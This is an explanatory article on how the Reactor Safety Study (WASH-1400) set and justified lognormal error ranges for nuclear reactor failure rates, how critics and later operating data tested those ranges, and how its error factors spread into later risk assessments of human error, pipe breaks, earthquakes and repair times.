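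The staff would have preferred the team to carry the uncertainty about release sizes through the consequence calculation. Lewis and colleagues were harsher, calling smoothing "arbitrary, unnecessary, and plain wrong," although its numerical effect was not large and it raised the estimated risk. They said there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the estimate.

Two other staff comments concerned the error ranges. The staff wrote that the study asserted the uncertainty of its final risk figures without any supporting calculation, and that its estimates of core melting, radioactive releases and health effects made little attempt to account for uncertainty. They also asked what would happen if several small errors all went in the same direction. The study had argued at various points that some quantity did not need to be accurate because it could not change the result much. But if three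 quantities that are multiplied together are each wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of eight.

### The study's reply

The team published its answers in the NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975). About 90 organizations and individuals had sent roughly 1,800 pages, and the team judged that most of the comments needed no response. It wrote a new overview of its methods because the draft had scattered the explanation over many appendices. It also added an analysis of electrical fires and tripled its estimate of the probability that operators would be unable to stop the nuclear reaction in certain accidents at boiling-water reactors.

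These changes had little effect on the main result. The estimated probability of a core melt was 6 in 100,000 per reactor-year in the draft and 5 in 100,000 in the final version. The final version kept the lognormal, the medians and the smoothing.

The revision was also an accidental test of the study's error ranges. The draft had given its predicted consequences an error band of a factor of three in each direction. According to the NRC, all of them stayed within that band except the average number of delayed cancers, which rose by a factor of seven, mainly because the draft had used the wrong value for how quickly radioactive cesium disappears from the environment. Yet the team also listed a sixfold increase in early illnesses, a fivefold increase in the area needing decontamination and a tenfold increase in the area that people would have to leave. These errors were in the calculation of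 consequences, so they do not bear directly on the failure rates, but they show that one wrong input could move a result well outside the stated band.

### Three control rods

Lewis and colleagues were most critical of the "square root" method, which uses the geometric mean of a lower and an upper limit to estimate how often backups fail together. Their example was the probability that three particular neighboring control rods in a boiling-water reactor all fail to insert when the reactor has to shut down.

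The study took the probability that a single rod fails as about 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. Its two limits for all three rods were:

lower limit (independent failures) = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹²

upper limit (when one rod fails, there is a 1 percent chance that all three do) = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶

The geometric mean of these limits is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

The committee objected to how the study averaged over models, not to averaging itself. In principle, an analyst can list every plausible model of how the rods fail, calculate the failure probability under each, and weight each result by the probability that the model is correct. The study replaced the full list with two models and assumed that a lognormal covered everything in between. Lewis and colleagues considered the lower limit absurdly low, and saw no reason to think the upper limit was equally far from the truth or that the weights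 were lognormal. A normal curve would have put the answer at the ordinary average of the two limits, about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times the lognormal result. They wrote that the degree of arbitrariness "boggles the mind."

The lognormal is also too wide here to give a sensible average. Its median is the geometric mean of the limits. If the limits are its 5th and 95th percentiles, the error factor is 1,000 and the mean is about 6,700 times the median, or 7 × 10⁻⁶. That is nearly seven times the upper limit the analysts had set, although the probability is supposed to lie between the two limits.

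The study had defended the square root method as a fallback. In Appendix IV, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained that the analysts used the range when further investigation had produced nothing better, and adjusted the limits if they had reason to expect a high or low value. In one example, two sets of amplifiers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being out of calibration. The analysts saw neither strong dependence nor strong independence between the sets, so they estimated the chance that both were out of calibration as the geometric mean of 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000.

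They also argued that common-mode failures rarely mattered much. They put the probability of such failures at no more than about 1 in 1,000 for active parts such as pumps, and single faults already gave many of the safety systems a failure probability at least that high. The argument holds for those systems but not for diesels, which fail far more often. The study listed exceptions, mainly human error, environmental conditions and outside events.

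Lewis and colleagues pointed to a later analysis by NRC staff as a better way to estimate shutdown failures. During a test at an American-designed reactor in Germany, operators had found the whole rapid-shutdown system inoperable, which was one failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault would last about two weeks on average before being found. The probability that the system would be out of action when needed was therefore about (1/659) × (2/52), or 6 in 100,000, four to five times the study's estimate.

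A single event is little evidence, however. The usual 90 percent interval for a rate based on one failure runs from about a twentieth of the estimate to nearly five times it. The study's figure falls inside that interval, so the German failure doesn't show that the figure was wrong. But the NRC staff's calculation has a clear source, and anyone could update it after the next failure. Where data were scarce, the committee preferred to report only an upper and a lower bound and carry both through the rest of the calculation.

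### An error factor that was too small

The study gave its final probability of a core melt a factor-of-five uncertainty. Lewis and colleagues concluded that this was too small, but they didn't have time to calculate a replacement. They could not tell whether the probability itself was too high or too low.

Several of their reasons concerned the inputs. The analysts had sometimes derived a whole distribution from a few data points. They had studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without estimating the uncertainty this added. They had also left some errors out of the final calculation, including errors hidden by the square root method and errors about how a containment building can fail.

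The committee did not object to the use of judgment in itself. It compared the study's engineers with the bettors who set odds at a racetrack, whose probabilities agree well with race results over the long run. But bettors see the results of thousands of races, and nobody had seen a reactor's pressure vessel fail. The committee singled out the estimate for vessel failure as needing extra caution.

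The width of the final range strongly affects the expected number of accidents. In the table, the median stays at 5 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years and only the error factor of the lognormal changes. The last column uses the mean rate to give the expected number of core melts in a fleet of 100 reactors over a century. At the median rate, that fleet would average 0.5 core melts.

| Error factor | Mean, per reactor-year | 95th percentile, per reactor-year | Expected core melts, 100 reactors over 100 years |
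|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (the study's figure) | 1 in 12,400 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 2,000 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 670 | 4.2 |

Operating experience in 1978 was too limited to show which row of the table was right. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. Even if the true rate had been 1 in 670 per reactor-year, the highest in the table, the chance of seeing no core melt in that time would have been 64 percent.

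Despite these criticisms, Lewis and colleagues considered fault trees and event trees a sound method and urged the NRC to use them more widely. They trusted the study's ranking of accidents more than its absolute probabilities. One committee member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that analysts could ever use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could prove. EPRI, the electric utilities' research institute, found that the committee's review generally agreed with EPRI's earlier reviews.

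### The NRC's response in January 1979

The NRC's commissioners accepted the committee's main findings in a policy statement in January 1979. They withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary, which the committee had called a poor description of the full report. They also said they did not consider the study's numerical estimate of overall reactor accident risk reliable. NRC staff could still use parts of the study where the data were good enough. The commissioners did not tell analysts to stop using the lognormal, which the committee had accepted for most of the data.

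The committee had also complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect the study's finding that small leaks of cooling water, operating disturbances and human error contributed heavily to the risk. In March 1979, about ten weeks after the policy statement, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor's fuel melted.

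## Did failure rates measured later fall inside the ranges?

Reactor failures after 1975 offered the independent test of the Reactor Safety Study's ranges that the 1972 records could not.

A later failure rate can fall outside a range because the analysts misjudged the median or made the range too narrow. The equipment may also have changed, in which case the range could have been right when they set it. A single miss is weak evidence of a bad range, since one rate in ten should fall outside a well-calibrated 90% interval.

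### Diesels and valves around 2000

*Historical perspective on failure rates for US commercial reactor components* (Eide, 2003) compared recent failure rates with those of the 1970s and 1980s and found that many had fallen. The NRC's *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Eide et al., 2007) gives rates for 51 component types. Most of its data cover 1998 to 2002, when the United States had 103 operating reactors, and come from a database to which every plant reports its failures.

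The table compares three of the newer averages with the 1975 ranges. The rate for a running diesel is Eide's 2003 figure, as given in Kelly and Smith's 2009 slides for an NRC training course, *Bayesian Inference in Risk Assessment*.

| Component and failure | 1975 range | Later average | Position in the 1975 range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generator fails to start, per demand | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.0045 | Below the bottom by a factor of 2.2 |
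| Diesel generator fails to run, per hour | 0.0003 to 0.03 | 0.0012 | Near the 25th percentile |
| Motor-operated valve fails to open or close, per demand | 0.0003 to 0.003 | 0.0011 | Near the median |

One of the three measured rates falls outside its range. Three cases are too few to estimate a miss rate, but both diesel rates were well below the study's medians, so the study overestimated the failure rates of diesels as they were in 2000.

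Even when a range contains the later rate, the distribution's mean can be far too high. The study's lognormal for a running diesel has a mean of 0.008 per hour, nearly seven times the later average, which lies well inside the range. For a diesel failing to start, the study's mean is about nine times the later rate. Only the valve's mean, 0.0013, is close to the later figure.

Two earlier estimates of the valve failure rate were about three times the 2007 figure, at the top of the 1975 range. One was made for the NRC from data of around 1980, and the other at the Department of Energy's Savannah River Site from data of around 1990. An analyst who checked the study's valve median in 1990 would have concluded that it was too low.

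### Better equipment or a wrong estimate?

In the 1972 records, diesels failed to start at an average rate of 0.034 per demand, almost exactly the study's median, so the median was about right for that year. Diesels then became more reliable, and the later average is less than a seventh of the 1972 average.

The NRC also attributes the lower rates to better performance by the industry. Its graph for diesels starts at 0.038 failures per demand around 1970, which is probably the study's own estimate, because a lognormal with a median of 0.03 and an error factor of 3 has a mean of 0.038. The graph's combined failure figure for starting and then running for eight hours falls from 0.10, which also matches the study's means, to 0.013. The 1972 count independently supports the decline in failures to start, although the graph's starting points are probably not measurements.

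The NRC also tracked 18 kinds of plant upset, such as a loss of cooling water or an unplanned shutdown, in a database starting in 1988. It found a trend in 12 of them, so for those it used only data from more recent years. The most common kind, a general disturbance that shuts the reactor down, became less than a third as frequent as in the late 1980s. This is evidence that plant operation really changed, because counting shutdowns takes less judgment than deciding whether a leaking pump has failed.

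But the improvement was not steady. The fraction of time that diesels were out of service for testing and maintenance looked low in estimates from around 1980, peaked around 1990 and then fell by about half. The NRC could not explain why the earliest estimates were so low.

A change in how a component is defined can look like a change in its reliability. For example, the NRC's newer figures treat the sequencer, which connects emergency equipment to the diesel in a set order, as a separate component, so a sequencer fault does not count as a diesel failure, though it might in an older record. The NRC reviewed the definitions behind its historical comparisons and judged them consistent, but warned that comparisons without such a review can mislead.

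The study's analysts interpreted a range mainly as variation among plants, so a full test has to compare the spread as well as the average. According to Kelly and Smith, Eide's distribution for a diesel failing to start has a 90% interval of 0.00023 to 0.015. The top of that interval is 65 times the bottom, compared with 10 times for the study's range. Most of the extra width is at the low end, where the analysts had little information. If the newer distribution describes a fleet of 100 plants, about 86 of them have diesels that fail to start less often than the bottom of the 1975 range, while the analysts would have expected about five.

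For a running diesel, the study's range was too wide, rather than too narrow as in the previous case. Its upper end was 100 times its lower end, while the ratio for Eide's interval, 0.00011 to 0.0032 per hour, is about 29.

In studies covering roughly 1987 to 1997, the NRC identified some plants whose equipment did much worse than average. In data from 2001 to 2003, those plants generally performed about as well as others. They may have fixed their problems, or some may have had bad luck in the earlier period. Either way, the plants at the upper end of a range can change over time.

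### How often specialists' ranges miss

Research on how well people judge their own uncertainty gave analysts another reason to suspect that the ranges were too narrow. A well-calibrated expert's 90 percent intervals contain the true value 90 percent of the time, while an overconfident expert's contain it less often.

*The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques* (Winkler, Hora and Baca, 1992) reviewed such tests for the NRC. Two of them come from Roger Cooke, who wrote *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). In one, ten space specialists each answered eight questions about the reliability of space systems, giving 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. In the other, eleven specialists did the same for 36 measurements from experiments on how material disperses in the air. The table also includes a test of weather forecasters.

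| Experts and quantity | Number of estimates | Share that should miss | Share that missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space specialists, system reliability | 80 | 10% | 44% |
| Atmospheric scientists, dispersion of material | 396 | 10% | 27% or 37% |
| Weather forecasters, minimum and maximum temperature | 432 | 25% | 21% |

Winkler and colleagues give both figures for the atmospheric scientists, one in their text and one in their summary table. They also note that a few grossly overconfident scientists caused much of the problem, and that the group had very little training in probability.

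The space result is the closest to the Reactor Safety Study's problem. If the 35 misses were split evenly between the two ends of the ranges, the experts' "5th" and "95th" percentiles were actually about the 22nd and 78th. Britton and colleagues gave a similar warning, that experts tend to give something like the 25th and 75th.

But a team drew the study's ranges from many sources rather than one person's intuition, so individual overconfidence may have affected them less. Different sources could still share the same mistake.

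In a more directly relevant test, described by Winkler and colleagues, Mosleh and co-workers (1987) compared expert-judged repair times used in reactor PRAs with plants' operating records. The judged mean was within a factor of four of the recorded mean in 11 of 12 cases, and it was too high, and so cautious, in 9 of the 12. But the experts consistently underestimated how much the average repair time varied from one plant or component to another, so their spreads were too small.

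Good calibration seems to depend on repetition and quick feedback. Weather forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and find out the next day whether they were right. In one study, Chicago forecasters gave more than 17,000 probabilities of rain or snow, and the observed frequencies matched them almost perfectly. In an experiment by Alpert and Raiffa, business students received feedback on their first ten answers, and the share of true values outside their extreme limits, which should have been close to zero, then fell from 34 to 19 percent.

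The narrow ranges for components also covered only part of the uncertainty, because estimates for a whole system depended on the fault tree as well as the failure data. In a European exercise, eight teams estimated the failure probability of the same backup cooling system at a French reactor, and their highest estimate was 25 times the lowest. After the teams compared their descriptions of the system but kept their own fault trees, the ratio was 36. With a common fault tree and different data it was 9, and with the same data as well it was nearly 1. The teams had no measured value to compare their estimates with, so their final agreement doesn't show that they were right.

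### Widening the ranges

Several PRAs in the early 1980s corrected for overconfidence by widening the Reactor Safety Study's distributions. They kept the two ends of each range but treated them as the 20th and 80th percentiles instead of the 5th and 95th. This raised the share of the distribution beyond each end, which analysts called α, from 5 to 20 percent.

The calculation is short. The 80th percentile of a normal curve lies 0.842 standard deviations above the center, compared with 1.645 for the 95th. If the top of a range is E times its median, then:

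s = ln(E)/0.842

new error factor = exp(1.645s) = E^1.95

The exponent is nearly 2, so this procedure almost squares the error factor.

Martz (1984), in *On Broadening Failure Rate Distributions in PRA Uncertainty Analyses*, argued that the widening was usually excessive. He proposed estimating the spread between experts from their estimates with an empirical Bayes model, which uses the data to set the prior. Such a model can separate real differences between sources from error in each source's figure. If the logarithms of several published rates have a standard deviation of 1.0, and error in each figure accounts for 0.6, the real differences have a standard deviation of √(1.0² − 0.6²), or 0.8. A lognormal with that spread has an error factor of 3.7, compared with 5.2 without removing the error.

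In one case, Martz found that the popular method gave a curve more than 100 times broader than the empirical Bayes curve. In another, Martz could justify raising α from 5 percent to at most 12 percent.

The next table applies both values of α to the study's range for a diesel failing to start, 0.01 to 0.1 per demand. The last column shows where the later average of 0.0045 falls.

| Share beyond each end | Error factor | Ninety-percent interval | Mean | Percentile of 0.0045 |
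|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (original) | 3.2 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.3 |
| 12% | 5.0 | 0.006 to 0.16 | 0.051 | 2 |
| 20% | 9.5 | 0.003 to 0.30 | 0.081 | 8 |

Only the widest version contains the later average, but this is not good evidence for that version, since the later average was low because diesels had improved. The widening also extended the range upward, which no evidence supported. The mean doubled to 0.081, more than twice the 1972 average and 18 times the later one.

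The effect is worse for ranges that were already wide. For a running diesel, the error factor rises from 10 to about 90. The median stays at 0.003 failures per hour, but the mean rises to about 0.13, or about one failure every eight hours. Eide's later figure is equivalent to one failure in more than 800 hours.

Widening the range does help an analyst who will combine it with new data. Apostolakis, Kaplan and colleagues (1980), in *Data Specialization for Plant Specific Risk Studies*, proposed using distributions from the literature as priors and updating them with each plant's own records. If the prior is too narrow, those records have little influence. Suppose a plant's diesels fail once in 200 tests, a rate of 0.005. With the study's original range as the prior, the posterior median is about 0.013, or 2.6 times the observed rate. With the widened range, it is about 0.0076. A plant with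 three diesels, each tested monthly, would need more than five years to complete 200 tests.

The expert tests partly support both positions. Raising α to 20 percent assumes that the original ranges would miss 40 percent of the time, which is close to the result for the space specialists. Martz's 12 percent implies a miss rate of 24 percent, close to the lower figure for the atmospheric scientists. But neither test used the study's own ranges, and applying one value of α to every component ignores that the evidence was better for some components than for others.

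### Pumps, core melts and reactor-years

Reactor operating records test pump failure rates much better than core-melt frequencies, because pumps fail often enough to give a useful count. The analysts' figures for 1972 imply about 10,000 pump demands at 17 plants, or nearly 600 per plant. At that rate, 4,000 reactor-years would produce more than two million demands. If pumps fail once in 1,000 demands, there would be about 2,350 failures, enough to estimate the average failure rate to within about 3 percent.

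The rate at a single plant is harder to measure. Ten years at one plant would produce about six pump failures, which determine its rate only to within a factor of about two. That is still useful for checking a range whose top is ten times its bottom. Rates for individual machines are even harder to measure, because for many types of component in the NRC's data, more than 90 percent of the components had no failures in five years.

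The Reactor Safety Study's median estimate of the core melt rate was 5 per 100,000 reactor-years, or 0.2 expected core melts in 4,000 reactor-years. The chance of at least one in that time is 18 percent if the median is right, 63 percent if the true rate is at the top of the study's range and 4 percent if it is at the bottom. Any of these rates could plausibly produce either no core melts or one.

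EPRI, the utilities' research institute, used operating experience to answer the Lewis Committee's finding that WASH-1400 had "greatly understated" its error bounds. An EPRI report accepted that the study might have understated them, but not necessarily greatly. An article in *Nuclear Technology*, *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981), compared the study's predictions with experience at American commercial reactors, then at all the world's light-water reactors, and finally at those plus the US Navy's. It concluded that the study's median could be too low by at most a factor of four, and that its uncertainty could grow by at most the same factor.

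This defense is weaker than it sounds. A median four times higher would be 2 core melts per 10,000 reactor-years. Ruling out any higher rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 15,000 reactor-years without a core melt. The largest commercial reactors had accumulated only about 300 by 1978, so the argument depended on adding other reactors, including naval ones, and on expected future experience. Naval reactors differ from power plants in size and in how crews run them, so adding them raises the same problem the study had with military data.

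The limits are also consistent with a much higher risk. If the error factor were 20 instead of 5, with the same median, the mean core-melt rate would be 1 in 3,800 per reactor-year instead of 1 in 12,400.

The United States has had roughly 100 power reactors for about four decades, or some 4,000 reactor-years, and one core melt, at Three Mile Island in 1979. This record alone gives a rate of 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, five times the study's median and exactly at the top of its range. But because the rate is based on one event, its ninety-percent interval runs from 1 in 78,000 to 1 in 840, which includes the study's median. In the worldwide record, the three reactors that melted at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 count as fewer than three independent events, because one tsunami disabled all three.

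An analyst can combine the study's estimate with the American record by using the study's lognormal as the prior:

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study's estimate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| After one core melt in 4,000 reactor-years | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 3,200 |

Four decades of operation moved the median by less than a factor of two and reduced the error factor only from 5 to about 4. The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, although plants changed after Three Mile Island and many components became more reliable.

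Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, describe the same difficulty in safety work generally. People get better at estimating when they find out whether their estimates were right, but standards for safety-critical systems set target failure rates too low for anyone to demonstrate, so engineers who estimate those rates never learn how accurate they were. An engineer can check an estimate of how often a pump fails within a few years, but may not see enough core-melt accidents in a whole career to check an estimate of their frequency.

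## How did error factors spread, and where are they still used?

Analysts who assessed other reactors after 1975 could take failure rates from the Reactor Safety Study's tables. PRA manuals soon repeated the study's medians and error factors, and analysts began to describe other quantities the same way, including repair times, human error probabilities and the strength of equipment in earthquakes.

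### The procedures guides

In its 1983 *PRA Procedures Guide*, the NRC named the Reactor Safety Study and an IEEE data manual as two sources of failure rates that earlier PRAs had used. The manual from the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, was based on the pooled opinions of some 200 experts. The NRC also drafted a guide for a program it was considering that would require many plants to carry out PRAs. In that draft, it credited the *PRA Procedures Guide* and a manual from an earlier program, the Interim Reliability Evaluation Program. The IAEA, the international agency for nuclear energy, included figures from American guides in its own database.

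This borrowing made it hard to know how many independent sources supported a number. If a manual, a plant's PRA and an international data base all list an error factor of 3 for a pump, all three values may come from the Reactor Safety Study. The IAEA evidently saw the problem, because its description of the data base covers how independent each American guide is.

The 1983 guide includes sample forms for recording data, with these entries:

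| Event | Median probability | Error factor | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve fails to open | 0.001 | 3 | 0.0013 |
| Pump fails to start | 0.001 | 3 | 0.0013 |
| Pump stops within 24 hours of starting | 0.00072 | 10 | 0.0019 |
| Clutch fails within 24 hours | 0.000024 | 20 | 0.00013 |
| Cooling pump and valves are out for maintenance | 0.0018 | 1.5 | 0.0019 |

Multiplying the running pump's hourly failure rate by 24 hours leaves its error factor unchanged. The probability that the pump stops within 24 hours has a lower median than the probability that it fails to start, but a higher mean, because its error factor is 10 instead of 3.

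The maintenance entry has a small error factor because it came from the plant's own records. The form cites the Reactor Safety Study for the clutch entry's error factor of 20, but the study's tables of mechanical and electrical parts contain only 3, 10 and 30. Although the entry was only an example, an analyst who copied it could not have traced the 20 to its source.

### Error factor 10

Some sources gave only a single "best" value for a failure rate, and the NRC noted that the analyst might then have to supply a second number, such as an error factor. The 1983 guide set no default for this number. An error factor of 10 was probably a common choice because the Reactor Safety Study had used it often and because it matches the engineers' phrase "an order of magnitude either way."

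An analyst who assigns an error factor of 10 to a part that has never failed is claiming about as much knowledge of its failure rate as one observed failure would provide. The usual 90 percent confidence interval for a rate based on one failure has an upper end about 92 times its lower end, nearly the same ratio as for a lognormal with an error factor of 10. Three failures give an interval about as wide as an error factor of 3. This comparison covers only the widths of the intervals, because the NRC advised analysts not to fit distributions to confidence limits.

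Computer programs also encouraged analysts to use standard curves. Some programs accepted only a few types of distribution, so the data analyst had to find the closest match and record any uncertainty this added.

When several sources disagreed, the error factor depended on how the analyst combined them. Suppose one source gives a valve a median of 0.001 failures per demand and another gives 0.01, each with an error factor of 3. The simplest method takes the geometric mean of the two medians, of the two lower ends of the ranges, and of the two upper ends. This gives a median of 0.0032 and a range of 0.0011 to 0.0095, so the combined 95th percentile is below the second source's median. The alternative, a mixture, gives each source's whole distribution half the weight. Its range is 0.0004 to 0.024, equivalent to an error factor of about 7.

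The mixture is more realistic if either source might be right. The IEEE had used geometric averaging for its data manual. In a simulation that the NRC cited, Martz and Waller found that this method gave good central estimates but generally made the ranges too narrow.

### From a hundred plants to one

The Reactor Safety Study treated each distribution mainly as variation among 100 plants. But someone assessing a single plant needs that plant's own failure rate, which is one unknown number. The NRC's 1983 guide allowed a prior to represent an analyst's degree of belief, physical variation between plants, or both.

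The two interpretations give the same prior when the analyst knows exactly how failure rates vary across a population and has no reason to think that this plant is unusual. Otherwise, an error factor of 10 could mean either that some plants have failure rates 100 times as high as others, or that all plants have the same rate and nobody knows what it is. Failures at one plant are direct evidence about every other plant in the second case, but much weaker evidence in the first.

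Stan Kaplan, an engineer who worked on several early PRAs, developed a "two-stage" Bayesian method that separates variation among plants from ignorance about that variation. The analyst lists many possible curves for how the failure rate varies across the population. In Kaplan's example these were lognormals with different medians and widths. The analyst then uses Bayes' theorem to weight each curve by how well it predicts the records of other plants. The weighted average of the curves is the prior for the plant under study, which the analyst updates with that plant's own records by applying Bayes' theorem again.

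A simplified example has only two possible curves, which start with equal weight. Under the first, every plant has a failure probability of 0.02 per demand. Under the second, half the plants have a probability of 0.005 and half have 0.05. Two other plants have each tested a component 100 times. One plant had one failure and the other had six. These results are about 4.1 times as likely under the second curve, so its weight rises to 80 percent and the first curve's weight falls to 20 percent.

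The new plant then has no failures in 100 tests of its own. This table shows how its record changes the probabilities:

| Failure probability per demand | Before the plant's own record | After no failures in 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 40% | 89% |
| 0.02 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 40% | 1% |

The mean falls from 0.026 to 0.007. The analyst has to leave the plant's own record out of the first calculation to avoid counting it twice.

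The NRC described Kaplan's choice of the lognormal as illustrative. Any family of curves would work if it included one close to the true variation.

Modern software can handle a continuous range of curves instead of a list. This version is called hierarchical Bayes, and its first stage is the curve for variation among plants. The analyst also has to choose a prior for that curve's parameters, including the width s of a lognormal, as Kelly and Atwood (2008) explained in *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability*.

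They applied the method to 23 sets of records on how often plants lost power from the grid. One set had five losses in 21.5 years, and another had none in 26 years. With a lognormal first stage, the mean was 0.10 losses per year and the 90% interval was 0.02 to 0.24, an error factor of about 3.5. A gamma first stage gave nearly the same result. The records were consistent with only small differences between plants.

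The method was much less stable for digital control equipment, whose failure rates varied by orders of magnitude. Earlier researchers had limited s to between 1 and 3.5, which is equivalent to a maximum error factor of about 320, and their mean failure rate was about 40 times the median. When Kelly and Atwood widened the range to 0 to 5, the median did not change, but the mean rose to about 160 times the median and twice the 95th percentile.

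Kelly and Atwood suggested that the median may be more representative in such cases. But predicting the number of failures still requires the mean, which here depended heavily on an assumption about s that the data could not settle.

### Human errors

PRAs also need probabilities for human mistakes, such as leaving a valve closed after a test or misreading an accident. In the 1983 guide, the NRC referred analysts to Swain and Guttmann's handbook of human reliability for many of these probabilities. Two other methods in the guide show why a lognormal can be awkward for human error.

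One method uses a curve that relates the time available to the probability that the control-room team fails to diagnose an accident. Analysts drew the curve by judgment and gave it a range of a factor of ten on each side, meant to cover the middle 80 percent of teams. Because the range covers only 80 percent, a lognormal fitted to it has an error factor of about 19 instead of 10.

A factor of ten on each side puts the upper limit of a human error probability above 1 whenever the central estimate is above 0.1. Estimates are that high when operators have little time, so the range includes impossible values for the accidents in which human error is most likely. A lognormal with a median of 0.5 and an error factor of 10 has 31 percent of its probability above 1, and its mean is 1.33. A Monte Carlo program could replace every value above 1 with 1, which would lower the mean to 0.55, but operators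 would then be certain to fail in nearly a third of the draws.

A risk study of a gas-cooled reactor in the 1970s avoided this problem by applying the lognormal to time instead of probability. The analysts estimated the average time that trained operators would take to respond, and gave that average a lognormal distribution. In their model, 63 percent of operators respond within the average time. This is the result for an exponential distribution, in which:

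probability of no response = exp(−time available/average response time)

Suppose the average response time has a median of 10 minutes and an error factor of 3, and the operators have 20 minutes. The probability that they don't respond in time is 14 percent at the median average response time, 51 percent at the 95th percentile and 0.2 percent at the 5th. This probability can't exceed 100 percent, however wide the lognormal is.

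The NRC checked some human error probabilities by comparing estimates from a method called ASEP with operators' results on requalification exams, in which they had failed 45 critical tasks. On average, the estimates were off by a factor of two, with little or no bias for the small probabilities but considerable bias for the larger ones. A factor of two is well within an error factor of 10, but an exam is less stressful than an accident, so this is weak evidence about how operators behave in an emergency.

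The NRC later used a beta distribution, which cannot exceed 1, in its SPAR-H method for human error. Many analysts still use lognormals for human error probabilities.

### Pipe breaks and expert judgment

By the late 1980s, the NRC was using expert judgment for much more than component failures. *Severe Accident Risks*, which the agency published in 1990 after two drafts, assessed five American nuclear plants. Panels of experts gave distributions for quantities such as the pressure at which a containment building would fail. Analysts combined these with uncertain accident frequencies, and for one plant, Surry, they calculated 200 alternative risk curves.

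Large pipe breaks are still too rare for counts to give a frequency, so the NRC later asked a panel of experts to estimate it. Brothers (2005) assessed the procedure in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*. The NRC's team asked the experts how many times more or less frequent a break would be than in a reference case, rather than asking for tiny probabilities directly. The experts discussed their reasons and could revise their answers. The team then calculated an overall frequency from each expert's answers and combined these frequencies using geometric means.

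If the experts' estimates follow a lognormal distribution, their geometric mean estimates its median. Using the geometric mean instead of the ordinary average matters because some experts' estimates differed from the majority's by several orders of magnitude, and were usually higher. If seven experts estimate one break in a million years and an eighth estimates one in a thousand, the geometric mean is about one in 420,000 years, while the ordinary average is about one in 8,000.

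Brothers considered the geometric mean a reasonable compromise, because an ordinary average would let one person determine the answer. Brothers also doubted that all the experts were equally qualified on every question, as an ordinary average assumes. That is a good reason to give some experts less weight. But if each of the eight had an equal chance of being right, the expected frequency of pipe breaks would be the ordinary average of their estimates. The geometric mean describes the panel's typical opinion and can greatly underestimate how many pipes will break.

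The experts were overconfident on the general-knowledge questions the team gave them for practice. Brothers argued that this did not necessarily justify widening their ranges for pipe breaks, since they might be better calibrated in their own field and using ratios might help. The tests that Winkler and colleagues reviewed are less encouraging, since the space specialists were badly overconfident even on questions about their own field.

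### Earthquakes

Analysts also use lognormals to describe how strong a shock a piece of equipment can survive. A fragility curve gives the probability that the equipment fails at each level of ground shaking, which engineers measure as a fraction of g, the acceleration due to gravity. The usual model is:

strength = A × R × U

A is the median strength. R represents random variation, since two earthquakes with the same peak acceleration can shake a cabinet differently. U represents the engineers' uncertainty about the median. R and U are both lognormal with a median of 1, and each has its own error factor, so the model keeps aleatory and epistemic uncertainty separate.

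Engineers get a cautious value for the strength by dividing the median by both error factors. At that level of shaking, they are 95 percent confident that the chance of failure is no more than 5 percent. For example, a cabinet with a median strength of 1 g and error factors of 1.5 for randomness and 1.8 for uncertainty has a cautious strength of 1/(1.5 × 1.8), or 0.37 g.

The multiplicative argument for the lognormal works better here than for most failure rates, because engineers often calculate strength as a product of safety factors, such as the design margin and the energy the structure can absorb. The lognormal also describes strength rather than probability, so the probability of failure stays between 0 and 1.

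The lower tail still matters because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones. In this example, the cabinet has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of failing in shaking of only 0.2 g. A plant's calculated risk can therefore depend partly on a tail that no one has tested. Seismic assessments remain common, and the IAEA published a technical report on them, *Probabilistic safety assessment for seismic events*, in 2020.

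### Current models

Lognormals also remain in models of operating plants. The PRA for two boiling-water reactors at the Olkiluoto plant in Finland uses them to describe the time needed to restore cooling systems after an accident damages the fuel. *Determination of Recovery Time Distributions for Water Supply Systems* (Wallius, 2024) explains how the plant's analysts obtain the distributions.

One analysis takes the 100 most important combinations of failures for each type of accident and assigns a repair time to each combination that disables the cooling system. For a fault that disables several pumps at once, it uses twice the repair time for a single pump. It then draws random repair times around these values and fits a lognormal to the results. For one spray system, the fitted distribution had a median of 1.8 hours, an error factor of 21 and a mean of 10 hours. This error factor describes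 how much repair times vary from one accident to another, whereas an error factor for a failure rate often describes uncertainty about one fixed number.

Wallius fitted lognormals to 27 combinations of cooling system and accident type and measured each fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect match. R² was above 0.9 in 16 cases and between 0 and 0.9 in four. In four others it was below 0, meaning that a flat line would have fitted better.

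The worst fits came from accidents that nearly always had the same cause. For earthquakes, the analysts assumed a repair time of 48 hours, so almost every draw came from one exponential distribution. An exponential density is highest at zero, where a lognormal density is zero. Wallius concluded that the lognormal was useful but suggested testing other distributions. The good fits don't show that real repair times follow a lognormal, because the analysts compared the curve with simulated repair times, not records of actual repairs.

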